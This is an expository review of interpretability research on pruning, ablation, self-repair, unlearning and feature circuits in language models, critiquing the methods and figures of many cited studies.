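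After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing {0,1,2}, and they could not recover {3,4,5} at any level of pruning. This suggests that the penalised training erased most of the network's ability on {3,4,5} before the researchers deleted any neurons. Weights that serve only {3,4,5} add to the penalty and do nothing for {0,1,2}, so training shrinks them. The tidy arrangement is therefore a property of the retrained network, and the surviving neurons are poor evidence about how the original network stored the skill.

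Developers can also use the original training to control where a model stores knowledge. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes work that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a language model's parameters, so that developers can easily remove it afterwards.

### Python in a language model

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, this time to keep its ability to predict Python code. They estimated each neuron's effect on the loss with first-order attribution. On one batch of Python documents, the logarithms of the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.80.

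Pruning by attribution did less damage at first than pruning at random, but further training on Python closed the gap. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions. The model pruned by attribution took 5,365 steps to return to the original loss of about 1.3, by which point the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. The researchers conclude that the model does not seem to have separate sets of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that attribution can identify.

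The initial advantage shows that the scores contained some information about which neurons mattered. The comparison also put attribution at a disadvantage, because the correlation between estimated and measured effects was only 0.05 for the residual stream's dimensions, so a fifth of those dimensions were selected almost at random in both models. Predicting Python draws on much of what a language model can do, including reading English comments, so it is a harder skill to isolate than {0,1,2}. The researchers did not measure what else the pruned language models could still do, so this experiment provides no evidence about unlearning.

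### Location names in DistilBERT and DistilGPT2

An earlier experiment went the other way and deleted the neurons most closely associated with a concept. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small language models to recognise names of people, places and organisations in text. To find neurons for place names, they ranked every neuron by

|average activation on location words − average activation on other words|

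They set the weights of the top half to zero, then retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs (passes through the training data). For comparison, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen neurons from DistilGPT2. The table shows F1 scores for all types of name.

| Stage | DistilBERT, top half deleted | DistilGPT2, top half deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
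| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In DistilBERT, the deletion reduced F1 by about 95% for location names and by 96% for all names together, so the damage was not selective. If the neurons had carried only information about locations, the model should still have recognised people. Deleting any half of a model may do this much harm, and Lo and colleagues report a comparison with random deletion only for DistilGPT2.

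In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more than four times as much damage as deleting the supposed location neurons, which makes it doubtful that the ranking had found the neurons the task depends on. Lo and colleagues emphasise that the model recovered more slowly after random deletion, but it also started from a lower score, and it gained more in the first two epochs (0.111, compared with 0.069 after the targeted deletion). Extra training could explain why the final scores were above the starting point, since the original model had only three epochs of fine-tuning.

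To see where the concept had returned, the researchers ranked the neurons again. Before the deletion, DistilBERT's last layer held the largest share of the salient neurons, 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from the last layer to the one before it. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept had moved to earlier layers. Any ranking has a top half, even in a model that retains no information about locations, so the shift supports their conclusion only in combination with the recovery in F1.

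Lo and colleagues propose that some neurons were "primed" to take over because they already responded to something similar. They compared the five words that most activated each neuron before and after the experiment. In DistilBERT, neurons that ranked high for locations after retraining tended to have responded to similar words before, but the scores varied widely, and the researchers warn against drawing a firm link. In DistilGPT2, most neurons responded to similar words before and after, whether or not they had come to represent locations.

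Lo and colleagues' main example of a neuron with old and new concepts is neuron 4148 in DistilBERT. It originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top five words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". They consider the neuron polysemantic because it responds to both place-related words and words from its original list.

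But "Egyptian" was on that list from the start, and four of the final five words are adjectives for a place or its people. The neuron may have broadened an existing response, much as Cammarata's recursive generalization would predict, though this doesn't explain the fifth word, "Bronze". The neuron's number also suggests that it is a coordinate of a layer's output, like the neurons of Haider and colleagues, rather than a hidden unit of an MLP block. Lo and colleagues place neuron 4148 in layer 5, which fits a count of 768 per layer, the width of DistilBERT's residual stream, with the embeddings as layer 0. If these neurons are such coordinates, a mixture of meanings in one of them is unsurprising.

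### Self-repair

DistilBERT needed retraining to recover, but some of the effect of a deletion can disappear at once, while the model processes the same piece of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for attention heads, the separate units of an attention block. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next word, before any later layer responds. They define

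self-repair = change in the score − change in the direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the 0.2 drop would underestimate what the head normally contributes.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. For some words it exceeded the deleted attention head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

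Part of self-repair comes from rescaling, without any other component taking over. Before a model scores the vocabulary, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. If the correct word's score is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the scaling increases by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect. They trace another part to a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop when the head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts.

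An earlier paper, *The Hydra Effect* (2023), found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another had a larger effect. It raised the question of whether to attribute the output to the layer that is responsible for it in the intact model or to the one that compensates.

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. As with neurons A and B under a shared cap, scores from the intact network miss both groups, because the three heads look replaceable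 and their backups look idle.

Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of ablating each remaining head both in the intact model and after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best attribution score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage did not expose the backups. When the researchers removed the main heads and froze the heads they had identified at their original outputs, the preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, so changes in these heads' outputs had compensated for much of the damage.

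Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups lie dormant. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found that one or two MLP neurons in each, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. Other neurons and directions opposed the core, but less so as the researchers weakened its signal. In Gemma-2-9B, one opposing neuron went from lowering the preference by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the signal.

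The relationship was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the core's signal, with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The constant "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the coupling strength. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing until the core fails and then switch on. Of the 81 neurons and other directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights.

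On this account, ablating a core neuron lowers the score by less than expected because it also removes the opposing effect of the neuron's counterweight. If the core neuron adds 3 to the score and its counterweight subtracts 1, ablating the core neuron removes both effects, and the score falls by 2. This drop correctly measures how much the network's output depends on the neuron, but it underestimates the neuron's own contribution of 3.

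On the same scale, zero ablation can strengthen or even reverse a neuron's signal instead of removing it. Suppose the core neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. The midpoint is 5, so the signal is +1 for the true statement and −1 for the false one. Setting the activation to zero changes the signal to −5 in both cases. That is five times as strong as before, and for the true statement it also has the wrong sign.

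Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task with a single-word answer, and tested only neurons and directions linked to words about truth or falsity. The linear relationship also stops holding beyond full reversal. Still, the experiment covers individual MLP neurons, whereas most earlier work on self-repair concerns attention heads or whole layers.

### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Developers who want a model to forget something usually retrain it instead of deleting neurons. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model's failure to answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

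In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks to detect whether any of several combinations of inputs was present. The researchers could read from the weights which neurons encoded each combination. They then made the networks forget one combination.

One method, gradient ascent, trains the network to do worse on the unwanted combination. It stopped the network from detecting the combination but left the weights that encoded it almost unchanged. Training on examples of the combination restored detection after a median of 7 epochs. Training only on other combinations also restored it within 60 epochs in 46% of cases, and in 83% of cases after a second method, which subtracts the weight changes associated with learning the combination. During this retraining, the weights moved almost entirely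 along the line of the original erasure, which Kodama and colleagues interpret as reversing the erasure.

A third method trains a new network to imitate the old one without showing it the unwanted combination. The new network's weights did not resemble the old encoding, and training on other combinations never restored the missing one. When trained on examples of the missing combination alone, the network learned it after a median of 17 epochs.

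### Three explanations of recovery

A feature may return because the deletion never fully removed it. The surviving neurons may still carry part of it, or something may be suppressing the effect of intact weights that encode it. The network may also have had redundant neurons that can compute the feature without any change to their weights. Or it may have lost the feature completely and relearned it from the retraining data.

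If a network has a spare copy of what the deleted neurons computed, the behaviour should survive the deletion even before any retraining. If it does survive, an experimenter can use Gong and colleagues' method to find the neurons that have become more important, and freeze them at the activations they had before the deletion. If those neurons were compensating, the behaviour should now fail. If it doesn't, the deleted neurons may not have been needed, or rescaling of the residual stream may have made up for their loss.

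If the behaviour disappears, the next step is to retrain the network on data that does not contain the feature. If the behaviour then returns, this suggests that part of the feature remained in the network, because the network could not have learned it from the new data. A failure to recover is less informative. In experiments by Kodama and colleagues, 54% of the networks treated with gradient ascent did not recover in this way, although their weights still encoded the feature.

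Finally, the experimenter can retrain the pruned network on examples of the feature and check whether it learns the feature faster than a control network of the same size, with similar training, that has never seen it. If the pruned network is no faster, it has probably learned the feature from scratch. If it is faster, something useful survived the pruning, though perhaps only simpler features from which the network can build the original, such as {3}, {4} and {5} for {3,4,5}.

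Lo and colleagues' results do not settle whether a remnant of the deleted concept survived. DistilBERT's F1 of 0.034 straight after the deletion is evidence against a working spare copy. But the retraining data was full of location names and there was no control network, so the model could have relearned the concept from scratch. Recovery within two epochs is not especially fast, since the original model had learned the whole task in three. Michaud and colleagues have a stronger case for a remnant in the networks where {3,4,5} returned, because they had shown how hard a combined subtask is to learn without its parts.

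## Language models compressed by pruning

Developers usually prune a language model to make it cheaper to run, so they want to keep all of its skills. Most methods delete individual weights, and developers judge the result largely by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Like overall accuracy, perplexity barely changes when a model loses a rare feature. If removing a feature raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, perplexity rises only from 20 to 20.01.

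### Magnitude pruning and Wanda

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a newer method, also considers the input that each weight multiplies. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the two scores as

magnitude score = |W|

Wanda score = |W| × ‖X‖

W is the weight, and ‖X‖ is the norm of its input, meaning the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a small sample of text called the calibration set. Both methods delete the lowest-scoring weights.

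Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 2, and a weight of 0.2 on an input with norm 10. Magnitude pruning deletes the second weight because it is smaller. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by the norm of its input, so it deletes the first weight, which scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, and keeps the second, which scores 0.2 × 10 = 2.

The pruning method Wanda compares only the weights that feed the same output, so every neuron loses the same share of its input weights. Magnitude pruning with one threshold for the whole model can remove nearly all the weights from one neuron and none from another.

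The norm favours inputs that are active often. Over 10,000 tokens, an input that equals 5 on a single token and 0 elsewhere has a norm of 5, while an input that always equals 0.5 has a norm of 50. A weight on the first input therefore gets a tenth of the score of an equal weight on the second. Each input to the matrix that carries an MLP block's output back to the residual stream is a neuron's activation. If a neuron is active rarely enough in the calibration text, Wanda can delete all of its outgoing weights, which effectively removes the neuron.

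The choice of calibration text can determine which skills a model keeps after pruning. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, pruned models with Wanda using nine different calibration sets. After calibration on ordinary web text, Llama-3-8B classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 95.6% accuracy. After calibration on SST2, it scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, even though SST2 is itself a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment.

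### Naming the neurons that pruning weakens

To explain such losses, Ding and colleagues propose Neuron Semantic Attribution. They take about ten texts from a task and have a language model pick out the words that matter most for the answer. They then score each neuron in the unpruned model by

score = (sum of activations on the chosen words) / (sum of activations on all words)

Ding and colleagues associate the highest-scoring neurons with the words that activate them most, and compare the neurons' activations before and after pruning. In Llama-2-7B, the activation of neuron 2194 in layer 15 on the word "badly" in a hotel review fell from 0.2112 to 0.0084 after Wanda removed half of the model's weights. They say this drop explains the pruned model's poorer performance on sentiment.

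The fall in activation is real, but the explanation needs more evidence. Ten texts are too few to show whether the neuron responds to negative sentiment, to adverbs or to damaged furniture, the subject of the review. The method also lacks an intervention, such as setting the neuron back to 0.2112 in the pruned model and checking whether accuracy recovers. Pruning did not remove this neuron. Its activation may have fallen because pruning deleted weights in earlier layers, which would have changed many other neurons too.

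The score can also be misleading in gated models, where activations can be negative. A neuron with an activation of 3 on "badly" and 0 on every other word scores 3/3 = 1. If its activations on the other words add up to −2.9 instead, it scores 3/(3 − 2.9) = 30, although it is less specific to "badly".

### Counting features before and after pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of named neurons. They pruned Gemma 3 1B by 20% to 60%, and Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by 30% or 50%, without retraining. For each original and pruned model, they trained SAEs on the residual stream in a middle layer. Each SAE had eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions, with 64 of them active for each token.

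Each feature an SAE learns has a direction, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Borobia and colleagues count a feature of the original model as surviving if its direction and that of a feature from the pruned model's SAE are each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

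They also sorted the original features into fifths by how often they were active. The table gives survival rates in percent.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | All features | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 52.1 | 76.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 30% | 64.2 | 822 | 66.9 | 85.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 50% | 64.2 | 34,020 | 30.6 | 65.2 | 0.6 |
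| Gemma 2, magnitude 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 410 | 489 | 79.4 | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama, magnitude 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 51.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, Wanda 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 71.1 | 91.3 | 22.9 |

More features survived pruning with Wanda than magnitude pruning, and rare features survived better than frequent ones. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disrupt frequent features because they share many weights with other features, while rare features depend on more specialised sets of weights.

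The Wanda score would suggest the opposite, since it gives little protection to weights whose inputs are rarely active. The result would be reassuring if it holds, because perplexity doesn't reliably show whether rare features survive. But the pattern could instead come from how the researchers matched features.

### Shared starting weights

A number called the seed sets the random weights from which an SAE starts training. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on the same model, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched. But 83.9% matched between SAEs trained on the original Gemma 3 and on a version pruned by 20% with Wanda. A pruned model cannot be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, so most of these matches must come from something other than the similarity between the models.

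The most likely source of these matches is a shared seed. Borobia and colleagues say they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions. If both SAEs started from seed 0, each feature in one began with exactly the same direction as a feature in the other. They conclude that the match rates reflect real effects of pruning because the rates are 18 to 29 times higher than those between seeds. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of the seed, because the SAEs with low match rates had different seeds and those with high match rates apparently shared one.

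Two features can move a long way from a common starting point and still match. Suppose both start as the same vector of length 1, and training adds a change of length *r* to each, with the two changes at right angles to each other and to the starting vector. Their cosine similarity is then

1 / (1 + r²)

This stays above 0.7 until *r* reaches about 0.65, so the features would still count as surviving even if the SAEs learned unrelated changes, each nearly two-thirds as long as the starting vector.

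Shared starting weights would also favour rare features. In this kind of SAE, only inputs that activate a feature contribute to the gradient for its output direction. Over 20,000 training steps with 2,048 inputs each, a feature active on 1% of inputs gets a gradient at nearly every step. A feature active on one input in 100,000 gets one at about 410 steps at most, so it may stay closer to its starting direction. Some optimisers partly compensate by enlarging the updates for rarely active features, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

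A simple control would compare an SAE trained on the original model with seed 0 to one trained on the pruned model with seed 1. Borobia and colleagues trained three to five SAEs per condition, so they could already make this comparison, but they don't report it. Measuring how far each feature moved from its starting direction would test the explanation more directly.

The difference between Wanda and magnitude pruning is more informative than the survival rates themselves. If all the SAEs started from the same weights, a lower match rate still suggests that the pruned model's activations differed more from the original's, but it doesn't measure what share of the model's features survived.

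### How much of the model still worked

Pruning badly damaged some of the models. Magnitude pruning by 50% raised Gemma 3's perplexity above one million. Guessing uniformly at random would have given a perplexity equal to the model's vocabulary size, about 262,000. Even the unpruned Gemma 2 had an unusually high perplexity of 410, which Borobia and colleagues attribute partly to the short texts they used.

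Preserving more features also did not guarantee better performance. On Gemma 3 at 30%, Wanda preserved more matches than magnitude pruning but had more than twice the perplexity. According to the paper, Wanda consistently gave better perplexity, but its own figures for Gemma 3 show the reverse at 20%, 30% and 40%.

Llama pruned by 30% with Wanda is the most useful case, because its perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9. In that model, 95.7% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 56.5% of the most frequent fifth. The higher survival of rare features is therefore not just a result of breaking the model, though the problem with seeds remains.

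Another experiment in the paper avoids that problem by using SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original models. For Gemma 3, the share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after half the weights were pruned with Wanda, and to 7.7% after magnitude pruning. Gupte and colleagues also found that, on versions of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B pruned by 50% with Wanda, SAEs trained on the original models worked almost as well as SAEs trained for the pruned versions.

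These results support Wanda's advantage, but good reconstruction does not show that the model still uses its features correctly. The Gemma 3 model had a perplexity of 34,020 even though only 2.4% of its variation was unexplained. An SAE could also get a good score while reconstructing rare features badly.

### Do surviving features matter more?

Borobia and colleagues then asked whether the features that survive pruning are the ones that affect the output most. They compared the 100 best-matched features with the 100 worst-matched. For each feature, they encoded the residual stream with the SAE, set that feature to zero, decoded the result, and put it back into the model. They measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same.

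The best-matched and worst-matched features had almost the same effect. In the original Gemma 3, the average divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The largest difference in any of the three models was 1.2%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that whether a feature's direction survives pruning does not predict the feature's causal importance.

The divergences are suspiciously large for removing single features. Gemma 3's SAE has 9,216 features and uses 64 per token, so the average feature is active on only 0.7% of tokens. Passing the residual stream through the SAE changes it even if no feature is removed, because the SAE for the original model fails to reconstruct about 37% of the variation. If the researchers compared the ablated model with the model running without an SAE, as their description suggests, this reconstruction error could account for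 nearly all of the divergence in both groups. Comparing each ablation with an unaltered reconstruction would isolate the effect of removing the feature. Without that control, the experiment provides no evidence of a link between survival and importance, and only weak evidence against one.

The researchers deleted weights and measured how many features survived in the residual stream. Even a perfect version of this study could not show whether any particular neuron kept its role.

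### Wasserstein neurons

Removing weights impairs some neurons much more than others. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) identified these sensitive neurons from their pre-activations, the dot products that a neuron computes before its nonlinearity. Over many tokens, most neurons' pre-activations form a bell curve, but those of the few sensitive neurons have a very different shape.

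Sawmya and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution of a neuron's pre-activations is from a bell curve. They rescale the pre-activations to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, sort them, and pair them in order with the same number of sorted values from a standard bell curve. The distance is the average gap between paired values. A neuron whose rescaled values are −1 half the time and +1 the other half has a distance of about 0.54. They call neurons with a high distance Wasserstein neurons. In Llama-2-7B, one such neuron had a distance of 0.524, compared with 0.050 for a randomly chosen neuron.

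These neurons tend to produce very different outputs from similar inputs. Suppose a neuron has weights (−1, 1) and receives the inputs (10, 10.5) and (10.5, 10). The inputs point in almost the same direction, but the outputs are 0.5 and −0.5. Sawmya and colleagues measure this tendency with a score called mapping difficulty:

MD = average over pairs of (output difference / median output difference) / (input difference / largest input difference)

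Mapping difficulty and Wasserstein distance were highly correlated across neurons.

The example also suggests why such neurons might be fragile. The two weights cancel the large component that the inputs share, leaving only the small difference between them. If pruning deletes the first weight, the outputs become 10.5 and 10. Both are now large and positive, so a ReLU that previously let through only one lets through both.

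Sawmya and colleagues tested fragility in Llama-3-8B by pruning the weights of only 3% of the neurons in each MLP matrix. They used SparseGPT, which deletes weights and then adjusts the remaining ones to preserve the layer's output on calibration text. Pruning the Wasserstein neurons did far more damage than pruning random neurons. It also did more damage than pruning the neurons with the largest average weights or the largest mean or variance of output. When the researchers deleted at least 95% of the selected neurons' weights, the model's performance collapsed if those were Wasserstein neurons, but not if they were chosen at random.

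Pruning by magnitude would protect these neurons poorly, because their weights are slightly smaller than average. When SparseGPT could delete weights from any neuron, it deleted more of theirs than of other neurons'. However, sparing these neurons and pruning everything else more heavily did not solve the problem either.

### Entangled but not necessarily polysemantic

Wasserstein neurons respond differently to very similar inputs. Sawmya and colleagues call them entangled and believe they are a manifestation of polysemanticity, but a polysemantic neuron is one that responds similarly to different things, such as cats and cars.

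The Wasserstein distance could even be highest for neurons with a single meaning. A neuron that carries one feature, present on half of all tokens, has the two-valued distribution above, with a distance of 0.54. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so a neuron that adds up many small, independent features would have a distance near zero despite being extremely polysemantic.

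Sawmya and colleagues also sorted each layer's inputs into 16 clusters and made a separately pruned copy of the layer for each. Wasserstein neurons benefited more than random ones, which the researchers interpret as disentangling them. This does not settle whether Wasserstein neurons have one meaning or several, because a neuron with one meaning could benefit too. If one cluster contained the inputs where the feature is present and another those where it is absent, each copy would have a much simpler task.

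*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, describes the separation of similar inputs as a form of entanglement complementary to superposition. Knowing which inputs a neuron separates is not enough to determine how many features it carries.

### What the negative values do

ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero, while smoother functions such as GELU, which the Pythia models use, preserve some of the differences between them. GELU turns −0.5 into about −0.15 and −3 into about −0.004.

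Kong and colleagues found that Wasserstein neurons separate tokens within the range of negative pre-activations. They took one such neuron in Pythia 1.4B and examined the ten pairs of tokens it separated most relative to the distance between the inputs. In eight pairs, both pre-activations were negative. Most of the tokens were function words, and one pair was "for" and "the".

They then set negative pre-activations to zero in the 1% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in each layer. In gated models they did this to the gate, so a neuron contributed nothing wherever its gate had been negative. To get the same rise in perplexity from the neurons with the lowest distances, they had to alter about 50% of the neurons in each layer of Mistral 7B, 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

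The two interventions damaged different skills. Changing the Wasserstein neurons made the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while changing the larger set of other neurons had little effect on this. On eight tests of Llama's reasoning and general knowledge, changing the larger set raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the Wasserstein neurons. Changing the Wasserstein neurons did more harm on one of the eight, a test of truthfulness.

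Because the perplexities were matched, the loss of grammar was not simply a result of greater overall damage, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison with random neurons would be. The evidence concerns a group of neurons, so it does not show that any one of them represents a grammatical feature. Naming neurons from their strongest positive activations is also risky. For the neuron that separates "for" from "the", those examples would leave out much of what it distinguishes.

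### Pruning to preserve differences

In August 2026, researchers turned these findings into pruning methods. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, argue that pruning should preserve the differences between a neuron's outputs as well as their size. Their simplest method, Wisp, replaces the input norm in Wanda with the norm of the differences between randomly paired inputs:

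Wisp score = |W| × ‖ΔX‖

An input that always equals 10 has a large norm, so Wanda tends to keep its weight. Wisp deletes that weight first because the input doesn't vary between tokens. Deleting it shifts the neuron's pre-activation by the same amount on every token, which preserves the differences between tokens but can move the neuron to another part of its nonlinearity.

For each neuron, Wisp+ uses the pairs of inputs that the neuron separates most strongly relative to the distance between them. A third method, Whisper, makes a similar change to SparseGPT but keeps a small part of the original objective, because preserving only differences can be unstable. The researchers use the new scores only for the MLP matrices that feed the neurons, because Wisp and Wisp+ made results worse when applied to the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs.

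The table shows perplexities for Llama 2 7B, which starts at 5.12.

| Method | Adjusts remaining weights | 50% of weights removed | 65% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | No | 14.89 | about 37,000 |
| Wanda | No | 6.31 | 18.81 |
| Wisp | No | 6.25 | 14.61 |
| Wisp+ | No | 6.25 | 13.17 |
| SparseGPT | Yes | 6.09 | 10.64 |
| Whisper | Yes | 6.04 | 9.46 |

The new methods helped most when pruning was severe, and Whisper also improved on SparseGPT in Llama 3.1 405B. Pruning damaged Llama less than the smaller Gemma 3, and removing half of Llama's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity by only about a quarter.

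A pruned model can predict text better, as measured by perplexity, without its Wasserstein neurons keeping more of their original function. Kong and colleagues measured how well each pruning method preserved these neurons' mapping difficulty in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Wisp+ preserved it best, especially when it removed many weights. Wisp did about as well as Wanda, even though Wisp generally gives better perplexity.

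### Removing whole neurons

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (October 2026), Faumi and Sumanathilaka examined how removing whole units affects a known circuit. They deleted 30%, 50% or 70% of the MLP neurons or attention heads in GPT-2 small, chosen either at random or by the size of their weights, without retraining the model.

In one test, a language model had to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The original model preferred the correct name in 94.8% of sentences. Pruning 30% of the MLP neurons by weight size reduced this to 17.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the pruned model had come to usually prefer the wrong name.

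All 26 attention heads in the circuit remained, but the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output now mostly copied the wrong one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to "John", the wrong name, and 5% to "Mary", the correct one. These heads' direct contribution to the difference between the correct and wrong names' scores fell from +3.58 to −1.10. Checking only whether the circuit's heads remained would have missed this failure. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that deleting the neurons corrupted the information the heads use to find the correct name.

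Overall measures were also misleading. Perplexity on simple stories rose from 11.5 to 74.6. Removing 30% of the attention heads at random raised it more, to 140.1, yet that model chose the correct name twice as often. Removing 70% of the neurons by weight size raised perplexity to 18,934 but brought accuracy on the names back up to 42.2%, because the model was losing any preference between them.

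In a second task, the model had to complete phrases such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size cut its accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, and removing 30% at random cut it to 33.8%. MLP blocks do much of the computation in this task, so the deletions probably removed part of that computation.

In both tasks, removing neurons chosen by weight size did more harm than removing neurons chosen at random. The paper is inconsistent about which neurons were removed. It says in describing the method that they were the ones with the smallest input weights, but in explaining the results it says they were the ones with the largest. The greater damage is unsurprising if the largest were removed, but if the smallest were, then small weights were a very poor sign that GPT-2 could do without a neuron.

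The comparison with random removal has another weakness. The random method took the same share of neurons from every layer, while removal by weight size ranked all the model's neurons together. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in 12 layers, so removing 30% of them is enough to empty three layers. Some evidence suggests that the damage was concentrated early in the model. An SAE trained on the original GPT-2 had a relative reconstruction error of 0.44 at layer 1, which rose to 156 after removal by weight size and only to 0.69 after random removal. Removal by weight size may therefore have done more harm because of where the deleted neurons were rather than the size of their weights.

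Later layers may also have depended on the average activations of the about 11,000 deleted neurons. An experimenter could test whether neurons with small weights are dispensable by replacing equal numbers of small-weight, large-weight and randomly chosen neurons in each layer with their average activations.

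## A grammar circuit found by attribution, in neurons and in learned features

Researchers can start from one behaviour instead of pruning a whole model and checking what survives. They score every part of the model for its effect on that behaviour and keep the highest-scoring parts as a circuit. Several groups have done this for subject-verb agreement, with both neurons and SAE features, so the two can be compared directly.

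### The task and the two scores

"The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", and "The secretary near the cars" with "has". The noun closest to the verb is plural in both, so the model has to use the number of the subject instead. The output of interest, *m*, is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. Other versions of the task put a relative clause between the subject and the verb, or put the verb right after the subject.

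Two measures show how well a circuit *C* accounts for the behaviour of the full model *M*:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average output when the experimenter mean-ablates every candidate part outside the circuit, and m(∅) is the average with the circuit's parts mean-ablated too. Suppose the average output favors the correct verb by 4 in the full model and by 0 in the fully ablated model. If the circuit alone gives 3.2, its faithfulness is 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 0.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

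The completeness score reveals redundant copies, like the earlier neurons A and B. A circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because B still performs the same function when A is removed.

### The case for learned features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found that circuits of SAE features were far smaller than circuits of neurons. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The final version, published in 2025, adds Gemma-2-2B, where the figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. Eliminating the behaviour required removing only a few features, but hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

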